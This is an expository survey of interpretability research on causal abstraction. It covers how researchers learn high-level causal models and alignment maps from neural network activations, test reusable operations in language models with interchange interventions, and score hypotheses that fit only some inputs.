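Explaining attention heads in terms of features also lets researchers intervene on a head's inputs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Certain heads attend back to "Sally", apparently because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed this feature from "Sally", but only in the computation that determines where those heads attend. The model then predicted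 other typical names for an aunt.

The Python programs don't predict how a head's attention changes when a researcher replaces activations but leaves the text unchanged. For example, if a program attends to the preceding verb, a researcher could replace that verb's activations with those of a noun from another sentence. The head's attention might change, but the program's output would stay the same because it reads only the words. To predict the change, the program would need an alignment map for the information "this is a verb".

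## How can a causal model and its alignment be learned together?

The Python programs for attention heads lack an alignment map. Distributed alignment search learns a map, but someone has to supply the high-level model. A method that learned both together could start with only the network's activations and the effects of intervening on them.

### The equation and its useless solutions

Such a method has to find three things:

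- a high-level model H, with its variables and the rules that connect them
- a state map τ, which translates the network's activations into values of H's variables
- an intervention map ω, which translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on H

The state map plays the part of the alignment map. Write N(u, i) for the network's activations on input u under intervention i, and H(u, j) for the values of the high-level variables on the same input under intervention j. The requirement is then

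τ(N(u, i)) = H(u, ω(i))

for every input and every intervention in some agreed set. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running H. A weaker definition asks only for the same probabilities on both sides. As Saulus and colleagues note, a convenient distribution of inputs can then hide a difference in mechanism.

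Satisfying the equation isn't enough to make H an explanation, because some useless models satisfy it perfectly. If H has a single variable that is always 0, the state map translates all activations into 0, the intervention map translates every intervention into doing nothing, and both sides of the equation are always 0. At the other extreme, if H is a copy of the network with the neurons renamed, both maps change only the names, and the two sides are again equal.

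Limiting the number of variables doesn't exclude every copy of the network, because a model with one variable per layer can be exact if each variable's value is the layer's whole list of activations. A training objective therefore has to specify what H must account for and limit how much information each variable can hold.

### What earlier methods must be given

Most methods for learning abstractions avoid the useless solutions because a person fixes part of the answer in advance. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) assumes that both causal models are fully known, and that it is also known which low-level variables belong to which high-level variable. In the paper's example, two laboratories study lung cancer. One records smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, and the other records only smoking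 and cancer. The method learns how the values correspond, for instance which of the first laboratory's smoking categories match each of the second's.

Even this leaves a large search, because there are 55,980 ways to map ten categories onto three so that each of the three is used, and about three billion ways to do this for two such variables. Zennaro and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choices with weights between 0 and 1 and adjust them by gradient descent. They learn all the maps at once, because the map for smoking affects every comparison in which smoking appears. But a researcher trying to explain a network usually has no second model to match it with.

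In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) narrow the problem to finding a few high-level causes of one target variable, which the researcher chooses. One of their examples is a group of masses connected by springs, with the horizontal speed of the centre of mass as the target. This speed depends only on the sum of the horizontal forces applied over time, so a single high-level cause can replace a long list of separate forces.

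The method learns from interventions that add an amount to a variable instead of replacing its value. Many such interventions can act at once without hiding one another's effects. Training reduces the average difference between the probability distributions on the two sides of the equation. H can't be a constant because it has to account for the target. However, Kekić and colleagues also fix the shape of H so that the causes are independent of one another and each points directly at the target. H therefore can't represent a chain of steps, such as adding x and y first and z afterwards.

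Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane compare the requirements of eight earlier methods in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026). Their own 2024 method works for linear models and needs some paired samples, which record the same event at both levels. Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 method needs a person to sort the low-level variables into clusters and draw the causal graph between the clusters.

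The new method by Massidda and colleagues completes a partial high-level model. A person supplies the low-level causal graph and at least two high-level variables, such as a treatment and an outcome. The method then adds variables until the high-level model includes every common cause of any two of its variables. Otherwise, the model could misrepresent the influence of a hidden common cause as an effect of the treatment.

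One of their examples shows how the method decides what to group together. In slightly different notation, and leaving out random noise, a treatment T and an outcome O depend on a, b and c:

T = a + b + 2c

O = 2a + b + 2c + T

All three variables influence both T and O, so H has to include them, but it may not need three separate variables.

| Raise by 1 | Change in T | Change in O |
|---|---|---|
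| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 4 |

Raising c always has twice the effect of raising b, so one high-level variable, b + 2c, can represent both. The effects of a aren't proportional to theirs, so a needs its own variable. The method estimates the direct effects by regression and groups variables whose effects are proportional, which keeps it from simply copying every low-level variable.

In tests on synthetic data, Massidda and colleagues hid three to five high-level variables and supplied only the treatment and the outcome. The graph alone often allowed more than 10,000 ways to complete the model. With 20,000 samples, the method found the exact groups in at least 93% of cases when each high-level variable combined no more than three low-level ones, and in at least 80% of the harder cases. With less data, it usually split one true variable into several. Its estimates of the treatment's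 effect on the outcome were still nearly right, so a model can accurately predict an intervention's effect with the wrong variables.

The theory covers only linear systems, which limits its application to neural networks, since they are useful largely because they are nonlinear. The low-level graph is not an obstacle, because a network's wiring is known.

### Factors between neurons

Saulus and colleagues don't need a person to specify the high-level variables. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and they use these factors as the variables of the high-level model. Some neurons influence a factor, which then influences other neurons. They take this kind of graph from Lopez and colleagues (2022), who used it to learn causal graphs over many variables.

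Consider five neurons. X1 and X2 feed the factor Z1, which feeds X4. X2 and X3 feed the factor Z2, which feeds X5. To have some numbers to work with, let

Z1 = X1 + X2, Z2 = X2 + X3, X4 = 2·Z1, X5 = 3·Z2.

Saulus and colleagues prove that in any system of this form, the factors are a causal abstraction of the neurons. The state map computes each factor from the neurons that feed it. The intervention map translates an intervention on a neuron into a change in the factors' rules. For example, if a researcher fixes X2 at 10, the rule for Z1 becomes X1 + 10 and the rule for Z2 becomes 10 + X3. The intervention changes both rules at once but doesn't set the value of either factor.

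Unlike in the simplest alignment map, a neuron such as X2 can belong to several high-level variables.

### Reading the factors from the graph

Nobody can observe the factors directly. Causal discovery, which infers a graph of causes from data, can at best reveal which neurons influence which others. In the table, a 1 means the neuron in that row influences the neuron in that column.

| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 |
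|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Call this matrix A. The task is to split it into a matrix Q, which records the neurons that feed each factor, and a matrix R, which records the neurons that each factor feeds. Neuron i influences neuron j if at least one factor connects them:

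Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for some factor k.

This is a Boolean factorisation. It resembles ordinary matrix multiplication, except that two connecting factors still give a 1 and not a 2.

A matrix can have several such factorisations. For example, three factors could also produce the table: one from X1 to X4, one from X2 to both X4 and X5, and one from X3 to X5. Saulus and colleagues rule out this ambiguity with the anchor assumption. Every factor must have an in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor, a neuron fed only by that factor. In the three-factor version, X4 and X5 each receive input from two factors, so the middle factor has no out-anchor. In the original version, X1 and X3 are in-anchors, and X4 and X5 are out-anchors.

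Anchors make it possible to read the factors from the matrix. An in-anchor influences exactly the neurons that its factor feeds, so its row matches the factor's outgoing connections. The row of a neuron that feeds several factors combines those factors' outgoing connections. In-anchors therefore have minimal rows. A row is minimal if it has at least one 1 and doesn't include all the 1s of another non-zero row with fewer 1s. The row of X1 has a 1 only for X4, and the row of X3 has a 1 only for X5, so both are minimal. The row of X2 has both of these 1s, so it is not minimal. There are two different minimal rows, so there are two factors, one feeding X4 and the other X5.

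The columns show which neurons feed the two factors. The column of X4 has 1s for X1 and X2, and the column of X5 has 1s for X2 and X3, so neither set contains the other. Saulus and colleagues prove that if the anchor assumption holds, the factorisation is unique except for the order of the factors.

The assumption excludes some simple systems. For example, if three neurons each influence a different pair among three others, no factorisation has the required anchors. In a neural network, the assumption fails if a factor has no neuron that feeds only that factor. Saulus and colleagues consider it reasonable that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept, but they do not test this.

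### What the data cannot determine

The connections alone don't determine the values of the factors. If Z1 were doubled and X4 were equal to Z1 instead of 2·Z1, every neuron would behave as before. The same is true if Z1 is replaced with its cube and X4 is computed from the cube root. In general, any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values makes no difference to the neurons, under any intervention on them.

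Saulus and colleagues show that linear rules remove most of this freedom. If every factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, or every neuron is a linear function of the factors that feed it, only each factor's scale, sign and zero point remain undetermined. This matters for judging the results, because the strength of an ordinary correlation doesn't depend on scale, sign or zero point, but it can change if a factor is cubed.

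### The training objective

The method learns the graph and the rules together. For each pair of a neuron and a factor, it learns the probabilities of three options: the neuron feeds the factor, the factor feeds the neuron, or they have no connection. At each training step, it draws a graph from these probabilities, computes the factors from the neurons, and predicts the neurons from the factors. The objective rewards graphs and rules that make the recorded activations probable, which mostly means small squared errors. It excludes any neuron whose value an intervention has set.

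Training also has to satisfy three constraints:

1. The graph must have no cycles. In a layered network, every neuron that feeds a factor must be in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor feeds.
2. Every factor must have an in-anchor and an out-anchor.
3. The graph must be sparse. In the published settings, no more than a fifth of the possible connections between neurons and factors may exist.

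The second constraint needs a smooth version because gradient descent can't work with a yes-or-no condition. For each neuron, the method multiplies the probability that it feeds the factor by the probability that it feeds no other factor. Suppose X1 feeds Z1 with probability 0.9 and Z2 with probability 0.1. Its score as an in-anchor of Z1 is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If X2 feeds each factor with probability 0.9, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. If X3 has no connection to Z1, the total for Z1 is 0.90. This is below the required 0.99, so a penalty pushes the probabilities towards a clearer anchor. The penalty grows during training while the condition fails.

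The objective excludes the constant model, since a constant can't predict activations that vary. Each factor is a single number and the graph is sparse, so the model can't copy the network either. Saulus and colleagues also prove that the average mismatch between the two sides of the original equation is at most a linear function of the training loss, as long as small changes in the inputs of the learned rules produce only limited changes in their outputs. A model that predicts the activations very well must therefore be close to a causal abstraction. If its predictions are only moderately good, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

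### Tests with known factors

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on random synthetic systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. For each system, they trained dozens of models and kept the one that met the constraints and best fit separate data. They paired the learned factors with the true ones and averaged the strength of the correlations. The average was 0.83 across 13 settings in which at least one of the two kinds of rule was linear.

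The baseline for this correlation is well above zero. Randomly mixing the learned factors, which spreads the same information over different variables, still gave correlations between 0.58 and 0.65 in six of these settings. The unmixed factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in the same settings. The method therefore finds individual factors, but not reliably in every system.

In the simplest setting, with 16 variables and linear rules, a linear formula could recover the true factors perfectly from the learned ones, but the one-to-one correlation between them was only 0.88. The learned model had captured all the information but sometimes divided it up wrongly. This is a serious mistake in an explanation, like confusing x + y with y + z.

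When both kinds of rule were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63. Theory predicts a fall, since the factors may then differ from the true ones by any relabelling. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 for systems with 16 variables and 0.79 for systems with 64. In all these tests, the method was given the true number of factors, and its rules were linear or nonlinear in the same places as the true ones. This information would not be available for an unfamiliar network.

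### Divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits sum to a multiple of 3, so these two checks were natural candidates for high-level variables.

The method received the activations of the 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 numbers, plus 48,000 runs in which one neuron took a value from another input. It had no information about divisibility. The researchers then compared its factors with four quantities they expected to find and three that the task doesn't require. The table gives the best match for each, averaged over the five networks.

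| Quantity | Linear correlation | Measure that includes nonlinear relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

On the nonlinear measure, the overall scores were 0.72 for the expected quantities and 0.07 for the controls. On linear correlation, they were 0.41 and 0.03. The scores for individual quantities are a better guide than the overall 0.72, and they are lower on average. On the nonlinear measure, the four expected quantities average 0.48, and the best three average 0.58.

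The result for divisibility by 2 is strong, because the method found this factor without being given it as a target, and did so in networks that started from different random weights. But the rest of the table gives little evidence that the method recovered the full procedure. Evenness has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6, because every multiple of 6 is even. A factor that has a correlation of 0.80 with evenness and contains no other relevant information would therefore have a correlation of about 0.36 with divisibility by 6, and the measured value was 0.37.

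The nonlinear figure for divisibility by 6, 0.55, is higher than evenness could explain, so the factors probably carry part of the final answer too. That would also account for the 0.32 for divisibility by 3, because divisibility by 3 has a correlation of 0.63 with the answer, and 0.63 × 0.55 is about 0.35. So the table shows no clear sign of a separate variable for divisibility by 3.

The method may have missed this variable, or the networks may not have one. As Saulus and colleagues point out, a network might use a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. They also suggest that it might sometimes rely on divisibility by 5, which scored almost as high as the sum of the digits. More simply, one factor might encode the last digit imprecisely. The last digit determines divisibility by both 2 and 5, so such a factor could be weakly related to divisibility by 5 even if the network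 never uses that property.

The controls are also weak, because representing divisibility by 7 or 11 wouldn't help a network trained on divisibility by 6. The three directions along which the activations vary most would be a harder comparison. If they matched evenness just as well, the causal part of the method would have added little.

### Do the assumptions suit a neural network?

The proof that data can reveal the factors relies on assumptions from causal discovery, and a trained network violates some of them. One assumption is that no hidden common cause influences two of the measured variables. In the divisibility networks, all 32 first-layer neurons take the same six digits as input, and the digits are not among the 96 measured variables. Two of these neurons can therefore be correlated without either influencing the other, and a later neuron that depends on one will appear to depend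 on both.

Another assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are statistically independent only when the causal graph implies it. A network without randomness can easily violate this. Suppose X2 is always twice X1, and X2 alone determines X3. Once X1 is known, X2 provides no further information about X3, so the ordinary activations look the same as they would if X1 influenced X3 directly. Intervening on X2 reveals the difference, which is a good reason to include runs with interventions. But those runs made up less than a fifth of the data, and each changed only one neuron.

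A more basic difficulty is that every neuron in one layer of these networks feeds every neuron in the next. The matrix A for this wiring has an exact factorisation with two factors, one between the first and second layers and one between the second and third, and both factors have anchors. So if a factor can hold any kind of value, the theory's unique answer is a copy of the network with one variable for each pair of adjacent layers.

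During training, each factor holds only one number, which rules out this copy. But a single number can't carry everything that passes from one layer to the next, so the network no longer has the form the theory assumes. The learned graph is therefore an approximation chosen for its fit and sparsity, and the uniqueness proof doesn't apply to it. With three factors and 96 neurons, the sparsity limit allows about 57 connections. The second and third layers alone have 64 neurons, so the model has to leave some of them unexplained.

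The theory also assumes that the number of factors is known. For the divisibility networks, Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors and chose between them by how well each fit separate data. They leave open what the method finds when the number is wrong. It might merge two variables that the network keeps separate if there are too few factors, or split one variable if there are too many.

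### From correlation to a causal test

The figures for the divisibility networks measure correlation, which can't show that a network uses the evenness factor to compute its output. Saulus and colleagues propose steering experiments as future work. In these experiments, a researcher changes a factor and checks the network's output.

The learned state map makes such an experiment possible. With 15 as the base and 14 as the source, the network should output no for both, since neither is divisible by 6. We then run the network on 15, but change the neurons that feed the evenness factor so that the factor has its value for 14. If the network combines evenness with a separate check for divisibility by 3, it should now output yes, because 14 is even and 15 is divisible by 3.

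In-anchors would be the best neurons to change because they feed no other factor in the learned graph. In the real network, they also feed every neuron in the next layer, so the swap would test whether the connections that the learned graph omits matter. If the answer stayed no over many such pairs, the factor might still summarize the activations well, but it would not be the variable through which evenness affects the output.

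## Can reusable operations be discovered in pretrained language models?

Saulus and colleagues looked for the variables behind a single task. A pretrained language model handles too many tasks to describe with one manageable causal model, but it may reuse some operations across tasks, such as looking up a value in a table. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes attention heads in Llama-70B that encode a condition such as "is this a fruit?", and largely the same heads encode other conditions. *AlgoTrace* (2025) extracts vectors that make a model carry out a basic operation when researchers add them to its activations.

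Such a vector starts an operation but doesn't predict its result. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng look for rules that do.

### A law for each operation

The method works between checkpoints. A checkpoint is a layer together with certain positions in the text. It needs three things:

- a read map, which turns the activations at a checkpoint into a compact program state z, such as "the first record"
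- a write map, which changes the activations so that they carry a chosen z and leaves unrelated information alone
- a law O, which predicts the state at a later checkpoint from the state at an earlier one

On states and texts that played no part in the fitting, these should satisfy

read(run(write(z))) ≈ O(z).

If a researcher writes a state into the model, runs the model to the later checkpoint and reads the state there, the result should match the law's prediction.

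Chen and colleagues test whether two occurrences are the same operation by fitting one shared law to both and a separate law to each. If the shared law predicts new cases as well as the separate laws do, they treat the occurrences as the same operation, even if they lie in different layers. A flexible shared law could pass this test by containing two rules and switching between them according to the occurrence, so they also require it to make the same prediction for the same program state in both places.

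The first trials of this test used transformers compiled from known programs. One group of programs rearranges a sequence, for instance by reversing it or shifting it by two places. These programs contained twelve occurrences of six operations, which makes 66 pairs, and the test correctly classified all 66 as same or different. Fitting one law to both occurrences in a pair added no prediction error when the operation was the same, and at least 0.27 when it differed. Comparing which attention heads the two occurrences use gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, but this is a weak baseline. At most 12 of the pairs can be matches, so answering "different" every time would get at least 54 right. The gap in prediction error is therefore better evidence for the test than its higher score.

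Other compiled transformers turn and flip a square. The researchers learned laws from transformers that make one move, then chained two laws to predict the result of two moves. All 80 predictions were correct, covering ten new combinations from eight starting positions each. Applying the laws in reverse order worked only for the four combinations in which order doesn't matter, and failed for the other six.

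### Alice, Bob and Lima

Chen and colleagues studied pretrained models using questions about a small table of records. Each question asks for one of four fields, such as job or city, from the first or the last record. They describe answering as two operations, SELECT, which picks the record, and LOAD, which fetches the requested field from it.

Two records and four fields give eight program states. The search received Qwen2.5-14B's activations for these states without labels and tried all 840 ways to arrange them in a grid of two rows and four columns. For each arrangement, it fitted

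zᵢⱼ ≈ μ + aᵢ + bⱼ,

where μ is an average, aᵢ depends only on the row and bⱼ only on the column. If the model stores record and field separately, switching from the first record to the last should shift the activations by about the same amount for every field. The best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, and the runner-up 16.5%. When the researchers revealed the labels, the rows and columns matched record and field in all eight cells.

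This shows that the activations keep the two facts apart. It doesn't show that the model computes with them, since the prompts themselves differ in exactly these two ways. The next experiment was an interchange intervention. The source prompt asks for the job of the first person in its table, Alice, who is a doctor. The base prompt has a different table, in which Alice is a lawyer in Lima, and asks for Bob's city. The researchers copied the state after SELECT from the source into the base. The answer depends on what that state carries:

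| The copied state carries | Answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Bob's city |
| The source's answer | Doctor |
| The record and the requested field | Lawyer |
| Only the record | Lima |

Across many such pairs, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave the answer in the last row every time, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 83% of the time. The state therefore encodes which record to read, and the base prompt supplies the field and the value.

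The reference identifies a record by more than its name. In tables where two records had the same name, it picked out the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, while the name alone did no better than chance. The reference could still encode little more than "first" or "last", because none of the questions were about a record in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position controls retrieval at the ends of a list of twenty items but accounts for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle. In the middle, models also use the words in the question and direct pointers to the answer, so a SELECT that works on longer tables may need more than one variable.

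Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) had also proposed a variable of this kind before, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote by hand a causal model in which a language model marks items by their order and later uses the mark as a pointer. When they swapped the pointer between two stories about drinks, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which was not the right answer to either prompt. The Lima result follows the same logic.

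Chen and colleagues mainly add the laws. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's output followed the predicted state.

| | Qwen, numbers | Qwen, text | Gemma, text | Llama, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT law | 100 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 70.8 |
| LOAD law | 100 | 85.6 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| LOAD law applied to SELECT's prediction | 99.0 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 59.8 |
| Baseline for the row above | 94.5 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 0 |

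Qwen's 99% on numbers is the least informative result in the third row, because the baseline already reaches 94.5%. Gemma's 89%, against a baseline of 17.5%, is much stronger evidence that the two laws can be chained. The most direct evidence that LOAD is one general operation comes from tests on new fields. A law fitted on birth city, former job, age and weekly hours gave the right value for current city in 75% of cases, current job in 60% and commute time in 93%, while no control exceeded 20%.

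### Does the model use the state?

Writing a state into a model and getting the expected answer doesn't prove that the model normally uses that state to compute the answer. Chen and colleagues built two compiled transformers to illustrate this. Both store an intermediate value twice and behave identically, but the later layers read the first copy in one transformer and the second copy in the other. Changing the first copy produced the intended result in all 64 cases in the transformer that reads it, and in none of the 64 in the other.

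A pretrained model has no labelled copies, so Chen and colleagues compared two swaps between prompts with different answers. Swapping only the directions that the researchers' maps use changed the answer to the other prompt's in 89% to 99% of cases in Qwen and Gemma. Swapping everything except those directions did so in at most 0.6% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models' own computation runs through these directions.

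The conclusion is plausible, but a toy network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that the same pattern can be misleading. The network stores its input x as three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output doesn't depend on the first activation, and the second is always 0, so the network normally works entirely through the third. If x is 0 in the base input and 1 in the source input, swapping only the direction that mixes the first two activations equally changes the base's activations to (½, ½, 0) and its output to 1, the same as the source's. Swapping everything else instead gives (½, −½, 1) and leaves the output at 0. These results make the chosen direction seem to carry the whole computation, although the network never normally uses it.

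One way to check for the illusion is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. In the toy network, this leaves only the second activation, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap no longer does anything. If a swap in Qwen or Gemma kept its effect after this step, that would be evidence that the effect isn't due to the illusion.

Misleading directions are a particular risk when training rewards a large effect on the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained distributed alignment search on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. At the last state before the output, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying all 896 numbers of the state. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than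 the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way.

Most of this excess disappeared across fourteen models when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the full state rather than to maximize the effect. They recommend reporting the effect of the full copy beside that of every learned swap, because the full copy involves no training. If the full copy has no effect at some location, a learned direction that works there is not evidence that the network uses that location. The full copy can miss a state that matters only in combination with others, so they also test each location together with one other part of the sentence.

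### Joining operations into a program

If LOAD is a real unit, an operation from another task should be able to use its result. Chen and colleagues separately recovered LOAD, ADD and COMPARE from tasks about records, arithmetic and quantities. For each operation, they learned to translate either its result into a common format or an input from that format into the operation's own state. They never fitted two operations jointly. Copying the first operation's raw activations into the second always failed, while the translated values worked in 84% to 95% of cases.

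They then joined all three to solve sensor problems, which require looking up a station's reading, adding its correction and comparing the sum with an alert threshold. With an invented reading of 40, a correction of 5 and a threshold of 43, the answer is "above". They did not fit any part of the program to these problems.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Linked program | 81% | 81% |
| COMPARE alone, given the model's own correct state | 90% | 80% |
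| Question asked directly, with no working | 33% | 32% |
| Same steps, with each result passed on as text | 100% | 81% |

The 90% is the fair ceiling for Qwen's linked program, because COMPARE itself makes mistakes. The program was right on all 100 problems in which the sum was above or below the threshold, but on only 21 of the 50 in which the two were equal. Another test supports the claim that every step contributes. On 143 problems, the researchers made LOAD fetch a different station, chosen so that the new answer differed from both the old answer and the answer without ADD. The program gave the new answer every time.

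The experiment supports the hypothesis that the three recovered operations are separable and that their inputs and outputs can be translated. The linked program doesn't explain how Qwen answers such questions, because outside software runs each operation separately and carries the results between them. Qwen's score of 33% when asked directly suggests that it doesn't run this program by itself in one pass.

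### A list of answers instead of an algorithm

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reduces what people have to write down before looking for a variable. Distributed alignment search uses its high-level model only to compute the answer expected after each swap. The paper replaces that model with a list of the answers the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change them.

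In one example, the base question is what colour coconuts are, and the options are labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. The variable is the position of the correct option, and the list is the four labels in order. The source is another question, with labels K, B, Q and D, whose correct option is fourth. If the chosen directions encode position, the swap should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the base question.

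The training target comes from the model's own output, so training doesn't require the correct answer to either question. If the model assigns probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10% and 80% to the source question's four positions, training adjusts the directions until, after the swap, the model assigns the same probabilities to the base question's own four labels.

With the same amount of data and training, this method located position in Gemma 2 2B about as well as distributed alignment search did. Its accuracy was 89% to 92%, depending on the training objective, compared with 92% for distributed alignment search. It did worse than distributed alignment search on all six tests involving the continent, country or language of a city. Muratore and Mathis connect this with the model's uncertainty over the long list of possible answers.

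For explaining a network, the advantage of training on the model's own probabilities rather than the correct answers appears when the model is wrong. In 111 test pairs from school science questions, the model got the source question wrong. The swap transferred that wrong answer 86% of the time after training on the model's probabilities, and 72% after training on the correct answers.

Another trained version sets the variable without a source prompt. It produced the requested answer 95% of the time for multiple-choice position, but only 64% for the carry in addition, where guessing gives 50%.

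Writing even a short list can require knowledge of the task. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so whoever writes it must solve the problem and know what a carry does. With this method, people don't have to explain how the model computes a variable, but they still have to think of the variable.

### How much of the hypothesis was discovered?

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether several later operations use the same internal state. They compared four possible arrangements, including one shared state and a separate state for each operation, and chose the one with the shortest description length that still predicted the model's responses. This method selected the shared state in both pretrained models they studied in detail. On 16 small transformers with known arrangements, it identified 14 correctly,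 but it wrongly reported a shared state in one of the 12 that had none.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, averaged differences between activations to isolate a program's function and its programming language. When both differences were added to the activations for a prompt that specified neither, strong coding models often wrote the requested function in the requested language. The two factors combine additively, as in the two-by-four grid, but here people named them in advance.

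*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents an unsupervised method that rotates a model's activations and divides them into groups of directions, so that within each group every point has a close neighbour. A variable takes one value at a time, such as "Alice" or "Bob", so activations with the same value should be close together. On known circuits in GPT-2 small, the effects of interventions were, on average, more concentrated in single groups than with five simpler divisions. But the method doesn't identify what the variables represent or how one is computed from another.

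| Study | What people supplied | What the method determined |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Assembly* | Tasks, checkpoints to examine, the two-by-four shape, the kind of law | Which states belong together, the maps and laws, which occurrences match |
| Muratore and Mathis | The variable, its possible answers, the effect of a swap, the number of directions | Which directions carry the variable |
| Ma and colleagues | The later operations and four possible arrangements | Which arrangement gives the shortest description |
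| Christensen and colleagues | The factors and prompts that vary them | The change in activations for each factor |
| Huang and Hahn | A measure of closeness and a threshold for merging groups | The groups of directions and their sizes |

*Latent Assembly* shows experimentally that the state after SELECT carries a record rather than a value, that one LOAD law extends to new fields, and that the operations can exchange results. Each of these could have turned out otherwise. But the division into SELECT and LOAD was largely present in the questions, which always specify a record and a field. Because the search was for a two-by-four grid, it could not have found a third variable or a method that never separates the two steps. Chen and colleagues are therefore better credited with discovering how the models implement this division than with discovering the division itself.

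For a protein-folding network, nobody knows which factors to vary in the prompts or which answers to list. Researchers might avoid having to guess the variables first by using Huang and Hahn's groups as candidate states and looking for laws that connect them. They could then use the shared-law test and the swaps to reject bad candidates.

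## What if a candidate algorithm fits only some inputs?

Swaps rarely rule out a candidate completely. Pîslar and colleagues trained a GPT-2 small network to add x, y and z. In its middle layers, the hypothesis that a layer carries x + y fits better than the alternatives but still fails on many swaps. They ask whether a score of 70% in such a case would mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

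### Three ways to score 80%

Suppose we test the hypothesis that a location carries S = x + y on ten inputs, which make 45 pairs. A pair succeeds if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output. If 36 pairs succeed, the score is 80%. Any of these situations would produce it:

- The hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere. Number the inputs from 1 to 10, and let each one fail only with its neighbours: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on. That makes nine failures, and every input is involved in one or two of them.
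- The hypothesis is right for nine inputs and wrong for the tenth. All 36 pairs among the nine succeed, and the nine pairs that include the tenth fail.
- The hypothesis is right, but the alignment map is poor. The network stores S along one direction, and the researcher's direction is tilted by 18 degrees, so a swap moves S only nine tenths of the way. Three inputs have S = 3, four have S = 6 and three have S = 9. A swap between 3 and 6 falls short by 0.3, which disappears when the network rounds its answer. A swap between 3 and 9 falls short by 0.6, so the answer is off by one. There are 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs.

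The pattern of failures is more informative than the average. The largest group of inputs in which no pair fails has five members in the first situation, nine in the second and seven in the third. But the pattern can also mislead. If nine inputs had S = 3 and one had S = 9, the tilted direction would fail on exactly the pairs that include the input with S = 9, which would wrongly suggest that the network treats that input differently.

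The score also counts pairs of inputs. A hypothesis that is right for eight inputs out of ten, but fails on every pair that includes either of the other two, succeeds on only 28 of the 45 pairs, or 62%.

### Groups without failures

The first studies of this kind looked for groups of inputs on which a hypothesis never fails. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, studied a BERT network that compares two sentences differing in one word. Their candidate algorithm finds how the two words are related and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". They ran about seven million swaps at one location, one for every pair of examples, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which no swap failed. Seven million pairs come from roughly 2,650 examples, so the largest group covers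 less than 4% of them.

They calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. This check is useful, but a hypothesis with a high average success rate needs a stricter one. If each pair among 1,000 inputs succeeded independently with probability 0.8, chance alone would still produce a group of about 38 inputs in which every pair succeeded.

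A group can also have no errors because none of its swaps should change the answer. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore required each group to contain at least one pair whose swap changes the high-level model's output.

### Dividing the inputs among several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues found this kind of search too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps an input out of a group. They tolerate some failures and combine several simple causal models into one, which assigns each input to one of the simpler models. For example, the hypothesis might be that the network adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and computes the total directly when x is larger. On each input, only the variables of the assigned model have a value.

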